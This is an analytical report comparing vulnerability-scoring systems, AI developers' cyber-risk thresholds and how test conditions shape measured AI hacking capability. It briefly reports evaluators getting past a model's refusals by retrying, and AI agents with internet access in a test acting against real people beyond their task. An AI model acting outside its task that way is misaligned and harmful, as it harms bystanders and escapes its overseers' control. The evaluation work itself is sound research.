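NIST now gives priority to flaws that attackers have already used, flaws affecting US federal systems and flaws in critical software, according to eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026). Abdullahi's *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (2026) reported that the year's disclosures had passed 100,000 by mid-November. NIST is also considering more automation. It invited comments on a list of 30 questions until October, according to Poireault's *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (2026).

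Users of the NVD will therefore see fewer conflicting scores, even if the organizations' judgements are no closer than before.

### Clearer guidance and CVSS 4.0

The simplest remedy is to explain the questions better, as FIRST did in version 3.1. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) says that version clarified the definitions so that two people would be more likely to reach the same score.

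There is little evidence that the revision worked. Wunder and colleagues ran their survey after it, and respondents still disagreed on Scope, although those who consulted the official documents did better. No study appears to have measured agreement both before and after the revision.

Publishing the reasons for a score also seems to help. Some CNAs explain their scoring choices in public notes, which lets NVD analysts make the same choices. But these notes tend to cover only unusual choices, such as rating an attack as complex.

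Longer descriptions may help a little. In Zhang, Massacci and Zhang's regression, each extra word was associated with 0.2% lower odds of disagreement, so 50 extra words would correspond to about 10% lower odds. Descriptions of ten words or fewer fell from over 20% of the total to 2.4% after January 2025. But inconsistency rose among descriptions of 10 to 30 words, so length alone does not solve the problem.

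CVSS 4.0 changes the questions themselves:

- It splits Attack Complexity in two. One metric covers the defences an attacker must get around, and a new one, Attack Requirements, covers conditions that must already exist in the target.
- It drops Scope. Scorers instead rate the damage to the vulnerable system and the damage to other systems separately.
- It divides User Interaction into none, passive and active, which separates a person who merely opens a page from one who has to take a deliberate step.

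These changes address metrics that caused disagreement in earlier versions. Narrower questions should be easier to answer consistently, but having more of them gives scorers more chances to differ. CVSS's maintainers also needed several meetings after the release to clarify the User Interaction metric, and then revised their user guide. No one appears to have published a measurement yet of whether scorers agree more under version 4.0.

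### Decision trees and forecasts of exploitation

Two other systems start from the complaint that severity is a poor guide to what to fix first.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, or SSVC, came from Carnegie Mellon University in 2019. It replaces the score with a decision tree. In the version used by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, an analyst answers four questions:

1. Has anyone exploited the flaw, or published a way to do so?
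2. Would an attacker gain partial or total control of the software?
3. Could the attack be automated?
4. How much would an attack harm the organization's work and the public?

The answers lead to one of four instructions, from least to most urgent: Track (repair on the normal schedule), Track*, Attend, and Act (repair as soon as possible).

FIRST runs the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a statistical model that produces a daily estimate of the probability that attackers will exploit each flaw in the next 30 days. It uses data such as the flaw's age, the product's vendor, published exploit code and observed attacks.

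*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) compared CVSS, SSVC, EPSS and the Exploitability Index on 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. This Exploitability Index is a research model that estimates the chance of exploitation from a flaw's description and its product's history. Microsoft publishes a separate rating with the same name.

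The systems hardly agreed. The researchers sorted the scores into bands and calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was between −0.01 and 0.03 for every pair of systems. Only five flaws appeared in all four systems' top 100s.

Part of this result comes from the method. The researchers divided most of the scales into ten equal bands, but EPSS gives nearly every flaw a low probability, while CVSS gives most of them a fairly high score. The two systems could rank the flaws in the same order and still almost never put a flaw in the same band. The relationship between CVSS and EPSS was weak to moderate on measures that compare only the order, which is stronger than a reader would infer from kappa.

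The systems also differed in how much work they would create. More than half of the 600 flaws fell in the top three bands under CVSS, compared with four flaws under EPSS.

Attackers are known to have exploited 13 of the flaws. Twelve of these had CVSS scores of 7 or above, but so did many of the other flaws. EPSS gave nine of the 13 a probability of exploitation below 0.1 and one a probability above 0.7, and had not yet scored the remaining three.

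The researchers then checked EPSS against all 1,226 flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Only 19.9% had reached a probability of 0.5 before CISA listed them, and 22.4% had no score before then. They conclude that EPSS is unreliable as a predictor on its own. The test is harsh because a good forecast of a rare event will usually be well below 0.5. If EPSS gave 1,000 flaws a 5% chance each and attackers exploited 50 of them, it would have been accurate without giving any of the 50 a high score. Judging its accuracy would also require looking at the flaws that nobody exploited.

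EPSS scores also depend on who is attacking and over what period. Hellsten and colleagues applied several scoring systems to a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that hackers attacked in 2015. Vulnerabilities in substation equipment get very low EPSS scores, partly because criminals can't easily make money from attacking it. The researchers therefore extended the forecast from 30 days to a year by assuming that the monthly risk stays constant, which turns a 1% chance of exploitation into about 11.5%.

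Neither EPSS nor SSVC makes people agree about severity. Everyone who looks up a flaw's EPSS score on a given day sees the same number, but only because one model calculates it. SSVC deliberately lets organizations reach different decisions about the same flaw. Koscinski and colleagues found that all 13 exploited flaws were in the top category when they assumed a high impact on the organization and the public, but five were in the bottom category when they assumed a low impact. A single team did the SSVC scoring, so the study can't show whether two teams would have given the same answers.

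Koscinski and colleagues say the systems disagree because they serve different purposes. CVSS rates how dangerous a flaw is, EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to use it soon, and SSVC helps its users decide what to do about it. The researchers advise against averaging the scores because that could add confusion.

### Language models as scorers

A language model could score far more flaws than human analysts can, and apply the same instructions to each. In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025) gave six models the descriptions of more than 31,000 CVEs and compared their answers with the published ones. GPT-5 did best overall. The table compares it with a baseline that always gives the most common answer.

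| Metric | GPT-5 | Always the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Complexity | 85% | 84% |
| Attack Vector | 88% | 73% |
| Privileges Required | 72% | 50% |
| User Interaction | 89% | 63% |
| Scope | 77% | 68% |
| Confidentiality | 76% | 45% |

The models often got the same cases wrong, and combining their answers helped only slightly. The researchers attributed much of this to descriptions that omit important facts or word them ambiguously. The published answers are also an uncertain standard, because CNAs and the NVD often disagree.

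More text does not necessarily solve the problem. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models on 240 full reports from Huntr, which pays people for finding flaws. The vendor and the finder had agreed on a severity score for each report. With prompting alone, the best models chose the right severity band for 49.6% of reports, while always answering "Medium" would have been right for 39.2%. Extra training raised one small model to 56.3%, but the researchers chose its settings using the same reports, which inflates the result.

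The errors mostly went in one direction. Every combination of model and prompt scored at least 45% of the reports too high. When the prompt included a worked example, no model recognized more than one of the 25 Low reports. Feng and colleagues identify three misreadings behind this pattern:

- The models treated damage that a flaw could lead to as damage that the report had demonstrated.
- They took serious damage to mean a change of scope, whether or not it crossed a security boundary.
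- They filled gaps in a report with the worst case.

The reports contribute to some of these mistakes, because the people who write them usually earn more for a more severe flaw. A Low score is also harder to justify than a high one, because it requires some confidence that nothing worse is possible, whereas a single plausible attack can support a high score.

Most of the eight models are now old, and current ones would probably do better, but a more advanced model still made the first mistake in a small follow-up. A report showed that someone could change an account's email address without a password. The model inferred a full account takeover that was not in the report and scored the flaw 6.1. When the researchers rewrote the report to separate the finder's claims from the observed effects, the model's score fell to 4.2. They tried this on only four reports, and the two published human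 ratings disagreed on three of them.

If every organization used the same model in the same way, their scores would mostly match, but they could all be too high. A model trained on past scores also learns the habits of whoever produced them. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang rebuilt an earlier model that predicts CVSS answers and tested it on flaws from different CNAs. Its accuracy for User Interaction fell by about 40% on flaws from Wordfence.

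### Causes of disagreement and predictions for AI thresholds

The evidence supports five causes of disagreement, some more strongly than others. The predictions for AI developers' thresholds are inferences from software scoring.

- **Undefined or ambiguous terms.** Scorers split on Scope despite a published definition, and some organizations habitually differ from the NVD on one particular question. Inference: assessors of AI models will disagree most over a few words that call for judgement, such as "significant". Defining those words will reduce the disagreement but not end it.
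- **Missing context.** CNAs often know things about a flaw that the NVD doesn't, and scorers fill the gaps differently. Inference: outsiders who have only a developer's public summary will sometimes reach a different verdict from the developer. Those who assume the worst about what is missing will place the model in a higher tier.
- **Sharp band edges.** One changed answer can move a flaw from Critical to High. Inference: small differences in testing will change the label of a model that is close to a threshold, while models that differ considerably may share a label if the tiers are wide.
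- **Scorers with a stake in the result.** This cause has the weakest support. People who report flaws for money have a reason to exaggerate, but the studies don't separate that motive from other causes, and the evidence on vendors is unclear. Inference: a developer's rating of its own model will differ most from an independent rating on the points that outsiders can't check. The direction is hard to predict, because a low rating can avoid the cost of safeguards and a high one can advertise a powerful model.
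- **Scales that measure different things.** CVSS, EPSS and SSVC can disagree about a flaw without any of them being wrong. Inference: a threshold based on what a model can do and one based on the harm it is likely to cause will sometimes rank the same models differently, and a table matching one company's labels to another's would not fix this.

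## How developers word their cyber thresholds

Each developer defines its cyber thresholds in only a few sentences of its safety framework. Those sentences determine what it means when a company announces that its model has reached a tier, and whether anyone can compare that announcement with another company's.

The table below gives six developers' wording. OpenAI's comes from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and Google's comes from the April 2026 version of its framework. The Frontier Model Forum compiled the wording for Amazon, Meta and Microsoft as it stood in January 2026, along with a passage that Anthropic has since dropped. Words in quotation marks are the companies' own, and the rest is close paraphrase.

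| Developer and date | Threshold | What the model can do or cause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | High | Removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyber operations, including by automating complete operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" |
| | Critical | With tools, develops working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human intervention; or plans and carries out novel attacks on "hardened targets" from only a high-level goal |
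| Google, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Cyber uplift level 1 | Gives enough uplift with "high impact cyber attacks" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025, replaced February 2026) | Cyber Operations | Can "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by finding chains of zero-days or writing complex malware |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | None for cyber | |
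| Meta (as of January 2026) | Cyber 1 | Automatically breaks into a company-sized network that follows best security practice, from start to finish |
| | Cyber 2 | Automatically finds and reliably exploits "critical zero-day vulnerabilities" in popular, well-secured software before defenders can find and fix them |
| | Cyber 3 | Causes widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud and scams |
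| Microsoft (as of January 2026) | Low | Helps gather public information on threats but cannot meaningfully plan or carry out an attack |
| | Medium | Partly automates some tasks in a low-skilled person's phishing or impersonation |
| | High | Gives "meaningful uplift" to a low-to-medium skilled person attempting highly disruptive or destructive attacks, for example by finding zero-days |
| | Critical | Gives "meaningful uplift" to a low-skilled person in finding and exploiting "major vulnerabilities"; or enables a well-resourced expert to use new, effective strategies against "hardened targets" |
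| Amazon (as of January 2026) | Single threshold | Gives "material uplift", beyond other public research or tools, that lets a moderately skilled person find new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation |

METR's list of twelve published frameworks, from December 2025, also includes Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI. It includes no Chinese company.

Google has published four versions of its framework since May 2024. The latest keeps the cyber wording that the Forum recorded in January. It also adds lower thresholds for significant but not severe risks from weapons of mass destruction and from models that could undermine human control. Google has not set a lower threshold for cyber, so it has one cyber level, compared with Microsoft's four.

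### The attacker, the target and the degree of autonomy

Amazon and Microsoft describe the person a model might help. Amazon's example is someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive security. Microsoft mentions low-skilled people at both its High and Critical levels, and adds well-resourced experts at Critical. The cyber thresholds of OpenAI, Google and Meta don't specify an attacker.

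OpenAI and Google are more specific about biological weapons than about cyber. OpenAI's High biological threshold refers to "novice" attackers with basic technical training, and Google's refers to "low to medium resourced actors". Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons is more specific still, giving the example of a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading programmes.

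Cyberattackers may be harder to specify because a model that runs a whole attack needs little skill from its user. But if a threshold doesn't specify an attacker, assessors must choose one, and their choice matters because a model that greatly expands what a novice can do may add little for an expert.

The thresholds also differ in the targets they describe. Meta comes closest to defining its target, giving the example of a corporate network that is fully patched and requires a second proof of identity at login. OpenAI and Microsoft refer to "hardened" targets. Google names no target, and Amazon describes the value of the vulnerabilities but not the systems they are in.

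OpenAI's Critical threshold requires the model to work without human intervention or from only a high-level goal, and Meta's first two thresholds require automation. Microsoft's top two levels and Google's threshold don't require automation. Anthropic's old threshold covered either enhancing an attack or automating it.

Microsoft and OpenAI both have a High level for cyber capability, but they define it differently. A model that can guide a novice through a destructive attack, but can't run any part of it, meets Microsoft's definition. A model that can run a complete attack on a reasonably hardened network, but only after an expert has set it up, meets OpenAI's. Neither model is likely to meet the other company's definition.

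Even a single company's threshold can cover models with different abilities. OpenAI's High threshold covers both a model that automates complete attacks and one that automates only the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. It introduces these two abilities with the word "including", so other ways of removing a bottleneck could also qualify.

### Harm and the baseline

OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It uses this definition to decide which abilities to track. Its cyber thresholds describe only what a model can do, so a model can reach the High threshold without an estimate of how many people it might hurt.

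Microsoft refers to highly disruptive or destructive attacks, including on critical infrastructure, but doesn't specify how much damage. Amazon doesn't mention harm. Google's threshold depends on harm "at severe scale", but neither the framework nor its glossary defines the phrase.

Meta separates the harmful outcome from the model's contribution to it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes three levels of contribution:

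- At "moderate", the model gives no significant uplift towards the outcome, and Meta can release it.
- At "high", the model gives significant uplift but can't yet uniquely enable the outcome, and Meta does not release it.
- At "critical", Meta stops development.

The word "uniquely" implies a comparison with what attackers could do by other means. Google says in a footnote that it measures added harm against a world without generative AI. Amazon compares a model with other public research and tools, which could include rivals' models.

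A new model that is only as capable as one already available for anyone to download could therefore provide a great deal of uplift by Google's baseline and none by Amazon's. Google considers other public models only later, when it judges a release. The two companies could agree that the release was acceptable but disagree about whether the model had crossed a threshold.

OpenAI's cyber thresholds don't specify a baseline. Its biological threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and one of OpenAI's general criteria for tracking a risk gives 2021 as an example date. But the "existing bottlenecks" in its High cyber threshold could be those of 2021, April 2025 or the day of the test. Under the last reading, a new model that automates the discovery of vulnerabilities would remove no bottleneck if other models had already automated it.

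Meta's second threshold also moves over time. It requires a model to exploit vulnerabilities before defenders can find and fix them. As defenders get better AI tools, a model must become faster or more original to meet the same wording.

### Ability and expected harm

OpenAI's thresholds describe an ability, while Google's threshold describes a consequence. A model could therefore meet OpenAI's High threshold but not Google's, as Anterola and colleagues noted.

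A model that automatically finds and exploits vulnerabilities in common business software meets OpenAI's threshold if the vulnerabilities are "operationally relevant". Assessors applying Google's threshold also need to judge who would use the model, how often they would attack and how much damage they would do. If software companies used similar models to fix the vulnerabilities first, the added harm might be small.

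Google judges the level as if its own safeguards were absent, but it doesn't specify whether to count other people's defences. It does count them elsewhere in the framework, where it gives automated defence and social adaptation as reasons not to recommend stronger protection for the weights of a model at this level.

A model might instead help a very large number of novices run slightly better scams and extortion schemes, without automating any attack from start to finish. The total expected harm could be large enough to meet Google's threshold, but OpenAI's assessors would have to decide whether that help removed a bottleneck.

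Google's wording is ambiguous in another way. Suppose that without generative AI there is a 1% chance each year of a $100 billion cyberattack, and that a model raises the chance to 1.2%. The expected harm rises from $1 billion to $1.2 billion a year, an increase of $200 million.

In the cyber threshold, "severe scale" could describe either the attack or the added expected harm. If it describes the attack, the model could cross the threshold because it has added to the expected harm from a severe event. If it describes the added expected harm, the model could cross only if $200 million counts as severe. The first reading is more likely, because Google's lower threshold for weapons of mass destruction refers to attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm".

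### How far the thresholds have converged

The Frontier Model Forum sees more agreement than these comparisons suggest, and calls it an "emerging consensus". Its February 2026 report, drawing on expert discussions among its member companies, found that cyber thresholds typically include versions of two core ideas: a model that significantly helps people with limited expertise conduct sophisticated attacks, and a model that conducts complete attacks without human intervention.

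The table below checks that finding against the wording the Forum collected.

| Developer | Helps people with limited expertise | Runs a complete attack by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Partly (a moderately skilled person) | Partly (automates exploitation) |
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | No attacker specified | Partly (mentions automation) |
| Google | No attacker specified | Not mentioned |
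| Meta | No attacker specified | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI | No attacker specified | Yes |

None of the six companies' wordings clearly contains both ideas. The companies may fill the gaps in their internal descriptions of likely attacks, which experts at member companies would know better than outsiders. On the published wording alone, the companies have converged on a set of concerns but not on two common thresholds.

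The Forum also reports that nearly every company treats the discovery of zero-days as a major marker. This is true of five of the six companies, if Amazon's "new, high-value vulnerabilities" count as zero-days. But the companies place the marker at different levels. Microsoft lists zero-day discovery as an example of a High capability, while OpenAI includes autonomous zero-day exploitation of many hardened systems in its Critical threshold.

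The Forum acknowledges that frameworks generally don't cover help for highly skilled and well-resourced groups, although Microsoft's Critical level does. It also leaves open how to count uplift spread across many people. The six companies' thresholds include no rule for comparing a model that helps thousands of novices a little with one that helps a single attacker a lot.

The report recommends that companies agree on what "significant" uplift and "state of the art" security mean, but its own list of warning signs also uses terms without an agreed meaning. Under that list, assessors should check whether a model performs certain tasks, including attacking a "hardened target", "significantly better" than other available resources.

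### Anthropic's missing threshold

The Forum published its report on 13 February 2026. Eleven days later, Anthropic replaced the policy from which the Forum had taken its cyber wording.

Version 2.2 of that policy described a category called Cyber Operations but set no fixed level at which stronger safeguards would apply. The Forum still listed it as a capability threshold, so careful readers could disagree about whether Anthropic had a cyber threshold.

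Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) calls a comprehensive rewrite, removed the category. The current version, 3.4, has thresholds for four things:

- helping people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new ones
- misaligned AI systems in positions where they could do lasting damage
- automating research in important fields, including AI itself

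The policy's changelog doesn't explain the removal. Anthropic says the policy focuses on the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, so it may have decided that cyberattacks alone fall below that bar. As a result of the removal, the risk reports that Anthropic must publish every three to six months have to cover the four areas above but need not cover cyberattacks.

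Anthropic covers cyberattacks in a separate document, written to comply with a California law that requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) dates the document to 19 December 2025, two months before the rewrite. Anthropic says it includes a tiered system for evaluating models' capabilities, covering cyber offence among other risks. Someone who read only Anthropic's main safety policy could wrongly conclude that the company had no cyber tiers.

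### OpenAI's second set of tiers

OpenAI also keeps two documents, the *Preparedness Framework* and the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) introduced the second in May as an explanation of how its practices fit Californian and European rules, and called the first the foundation of its approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has three cyber tiers.

Tier 1 covers help that is no better than public resources, and also "material technical assistance" to attackers who use known methods. Tier 2 closely follows the High threshold, and Tier 3 repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word. But there are differences that could change a verdict:

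- **The harm is much smaller.** The legal framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. An attack that cost $5 billion would count there, but would fall far short of severe harm in the *Preparedness Framework*.
- **Tier 2 specifies who gets the help.** It requires substantial uplift to "small organizations", a condition that is absent from High. A model that only a government could afford to use for large attacks might reach High without reaching Tier 2.
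- **The examples for Tier 2 are demanding.** They include technical novelty, stealthy or aggressive campaigns, and consistency in spreading damage or avoiding discovery. If assessors treat the examples as requirements, Tier 2 is harder to reach than High. If they treat them as illustrations, it may not be.

OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, because one follows the law and the other reflects its own practice. The explanation is reasonable, but the difference means that an OpenAI model's label can depend on which document an assessor uses.

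OpenAI's wording may soon change again. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would revise the *Preparedness Framework* to reflect future models' capabilities and intended to involve outside organizations as its approach developed. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was already under way because models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds.

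In the meantime, OpenAI kept using the existing threshold. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* announced that a model called Astra had met that threshold. Late that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said a framework for the company's new training practices was still in progress.

The September announcement also restated the Critical threshold in plainer language, as a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws across many "well-protected systems" without "a person guiding each step". The original requires the model to work "without human intervention", which is stricter because a person who checked on the model once an hour would be intervening without guiding each step. The restatement also leaves out "all severity levels" and doesn't say the systems must be critical. OpenAI probably meant it as a summary, but many readers won't see the original.

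### Words that call for judgement

The evidence from CVSS suggests that assessors of AI models would disagree most over a few undefined terms. Such terms are common in developers' frameworks, often at the most important point in a threshold. Measuring how often assessors would disagree requires several of them to judge the same model against the same threshold, and no one appears to have published such a test.

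Developers use different words for the amount of uplift that meets a cyber threshold, and no published scale ranks these words. Amazon requires "material" uplift, Microsoft "meaningful" uplift and OpenAI's legal framework "substantial" uplift. Anthropic's old wording used "significantly". OpenAI places "material" assistance in the lowest tier of its legal framework, while Amazon uses "material" for its only threshold.

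Developers also use the same word differently. Google uses "significant" for a level of harm below "severe", while OpenAI uses "significantly" to describe how much a High capability increases existing risks of severe harm. In Google's cyber threshold, "sufficient" means only that the uplift must be enough to produce the harm described in the rest of the sentence.

**"Hardened".** OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds differ partly in whether targets are "reasonably hardened" or "hardened", but the threshold descriptions define neither term. Suppose a model breaks into a network that has every security update and requires two-factor authentication, but that nobody monitors for intruders. That network fits the example in Meta's threshold. One assessor might call it hardened because its software is up to date, while another might call it only reasonably hardened because a real company would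 have noticed the attack.

The *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to halt development of a model that reaches the Critical threshold until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Meta uses security "best practice" as the standard for its targets, but the Forum acknowledges that there is limited consensus even on what counts as best practice.

Whether a model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold depends partly on how vulnerabilities are rated, because the threshold refers to exploits of "all severity levels". It doesn't name a severity scale. Read literally, it requires a model to produce exploits for minor vulnerabilities as well as serious ones, so a model that found only the worst flaws would fall short. OpenAI more likely means that the exploits must include the most severe, but someone still has to decide which ones those are.

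If that person uses CVSS, the threshold is subject to the same disagreements among scorers, such as the split over whether an SQL injection flaw was High or Critical. A zero-day also has no published score, because the software's maintainers don't yet know about it. The developer would have to score the model's discoveries itself or wait for someone else to.

CVSS scores also don't measure how hard a vulnerability was to find, so a model that exploits a flaw rated Critical has not necessarily done anything difficult.

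Severity ratings will probably decide few cases. A model that can exploit many hardened, critical systems by itself is likely to have found some severe flaws. It can also reach the Critical threshold by carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets, which doesn't depend on severity ratings. A dispute over CVSS scores would matter only for a model that was close to the threshold and couldn't carry out such attacks.

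### Numbers and definitions

None of the cyber thresholds in the table contains a number. OpenAI writes that its legal framework "seeks to quantify" cyber capabilities and refers to "measurable thresholds", but it describes its three tiers only in words.

The companies do use numbers in their thresholds for automating AI research. OpenAI's Critical threshold there includes a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. Anthropic's includes a doubling in the rate of AI progress plausibly due to automation, or models that could replace all the company's research staff at no more than five times the cost.

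Anthropic's experience suggests that numbers and definitions help but can still leave a threshold ambiguous. Version 3.0 of its policy referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the progress of AI systems or the productivity of researchers, which differ because twice the research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. In April, version 3.1 specified that the phrase meant the progress of AI systems.

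In July, Anthropic revised the threshold again. It decided that a model would not cross the threshold if AI tools greatly sped up progress but other factors slowed it by as much. It also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The threshold had needed two clarifications in five months, even though it already contained a number and only Anthropic's own staff had to apply it.

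## How test conditions change a model's measured cyber capability

Two developers could use the same threshold and still reach different verdicts on the same model because they tested it differently. A published result such as "6 out of 10" depends on the test conditions as well as the model, and each developer chooses its own conditions.

### How a test produces a result

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models from several developers in The Last Ones (TLO), its simulated corporate network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and its later reports describe a procedure that runs roughly like this:

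1. Testers give the model initial access to the network, as if an attacker had already got in.
2. A harness passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the output, over and over.
3. The attempt ends when the model takes over the whole network or uses up its token budget. A token is a word or part of a word, and the usual budget is 100 million.
4. Testers record how many of the 32 steps the model completed, then start again. They usually make ten attempts.
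5. AISI publishes the average number of steps and the number of attempts that reached the end.

Tests can differ in their tasks, harness, tools, token budget, number of attempts, model safeguards and rule for what counts as success. Two results are comparable only if all seven conditions are the same, or if someone has shown that the differences don't matter.

### The tasks and the rule for success

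A model's score depends heavily on the tasks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, reports that an OpenAI model scored 59% on one set of attack scenarios. On another set, where models must find zero-days in real systems, the same model scored 63% on Easy challenges, 30% on Medium, 39% on Hard and 0% on Elite.

The Hard score is higher than the Medium score. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also scored slightly higher as the labels got harder (14%, 15% and 17%). Either the labels poorly predict what models find difficult, or there are too few challenges to show the real order of difficulty.

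The choice of tasks can also change how models compare with each other. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download. On 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. On the cyber ranges, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has few of them.

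Even a clearly better model doesn't improve on every task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. A company that happened to build its test from those tasks would conclude that its new model was less capable.

CyberGym has produced the widest gap between published scores. The best result on its full set of 1,507 tasks, which are based on real CVEs, is about 20%, according to Anterola and colleagues. OpenAI reported 81.8% for GPT-5.5 on a subset, using its own harness. The 20% figure comes from a 2025 paper that tested older models, so the gap reflects differences in models, tasks and harness, and we can't use it to determine how much easier the subset is.

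The rule for what counts as success affects a model's measured capability as much as the tasks do. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the Chinese model on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 tasks based on vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A model earns credit for each milestone it reaches, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses.

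Kimi K3 scored 32% with credit for partial progress, but 0 out of 41 when only the last milestone counted. The most capable models averaged 20 out of 41 under the stricter scoring.

On TLO, the stricter rule makes Kimi K3 look more capable. The model reached step 17 on average, little more than halfway, but one of its ten attempts completed the whole attack. So it can take over the network, but it usually doesn't. Developers' thresholds mostly describe what a model "can" do and don't specify how often it has to succeed.

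### Harness, tools and safeguards

AISI uses a simple harness for its narrow tasks and acknowledges that this lowers scores. A better harness can also make a larger token budget more useful. When AISI and Irregular tested models with large budgets, AISI added a tool that let a model keep track of more of its earlier work. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the two organizations couldn't say precisely how much of the improvement came from the harness and how much from the models. The evidence that harnesses matter is therefore less exact than the evidence on token budgets.

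The tools available to a model can change even when the tasks don't. AISI used to give models internet access in some cyber tests because a real attacker would have it. In August 2026, it reported that AI agents had used this access to act against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI paused its riskiest tests. In October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened the controls on internet access and was resuming most of its work. For tests that used to allow internet access, scores from before and after the change come from different conditions.

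Progress left over from an earlier attempt can also help a model, as a tool would. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by using the progress another model had already made against the same target. RAND treats this as a danger in real attacks. In tests, a later model may get credit for an earlier one's work unless testers reset the target between attempts.

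Safeguards affect whether a test measures a model's full ability or only the help the public could get from it. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the safeguards of the American models they tested. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, refused some narrow tasks, but AISI got around the refusals by retrying a few times.

Safeguards could reverse the ranking of two models. With safeguards off, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is much better at hacking than its GPT-5.6 Sol. But in OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for cyber help and Sol refused 59%, so an ordinary user might get less hacking help from Astra. For a threshold that describes ability, the result with safeguards off is the relevant one.

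### Token budget and number of attempts

The best evidence concerns the token budget. Anterola and colleagues cite gains of up to 59% on TLO when the budget rises from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. AISI found that no model it tested could complete TLO with a budget below 30 million tokens. A company that capped attempts at 10 million would therefore have recorded no completions, even for the models that complete TLO more than half the time with the full budget.

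On AISI's narrow tasks, each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points per doubling. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's tests were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

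A larger token budget also widens the gap between models, because newer ones make better use of it. AISI measures this with a time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours for one recent model, and from about 2 hours to 14 for the best models. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, since AISI has said elsewhere that its longest task is 12 hours.

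AISI still limits its regular narrow tests to 2.5 million tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the limit keeps results comparable over time, and that without it the success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon. However, the limit also makes the scores understate what the models can do. AISI proposes publishing a curve of results at many token limits. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the final score is only a lower bound on the model's capability.

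The cost of the same token budget also varies by model. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt at a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $85 could make one attempt with Opus or about 70 with DeepSeek. DeepSeek's model made the least progress on TLO of the models AISI compared here, but its cheap attempts might be better value on an easier target.

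The task determines whether one long attempt or several short ones works better. Ten attempts of 10 million tokens use the same total as one attempt of 100 million, but the ten short attempts would all have failed on TLO. Several short attempts would work better on a puzzle that a model solves in 2 million tokens whenever it happens to start with the right idea.

The number of attempts matters most when successes are rare. Kimi K3 completed TLO in one of the ten attempts that UK AISI and CAISI made. If they had made only five of those attempts, chosen at random, they would have had a 50% chance of missing that success.

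The number of attempts allowed affects any score that counts tasks solved at least once. Irregular reports such a score for GPT-6 Astra, which solved 20 of 22 short challenges. A model with a 20% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. Without the number of attempts, a reader can't tell whether a model solves a challenge reliably or only occasionally.

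### Saturation and contamination

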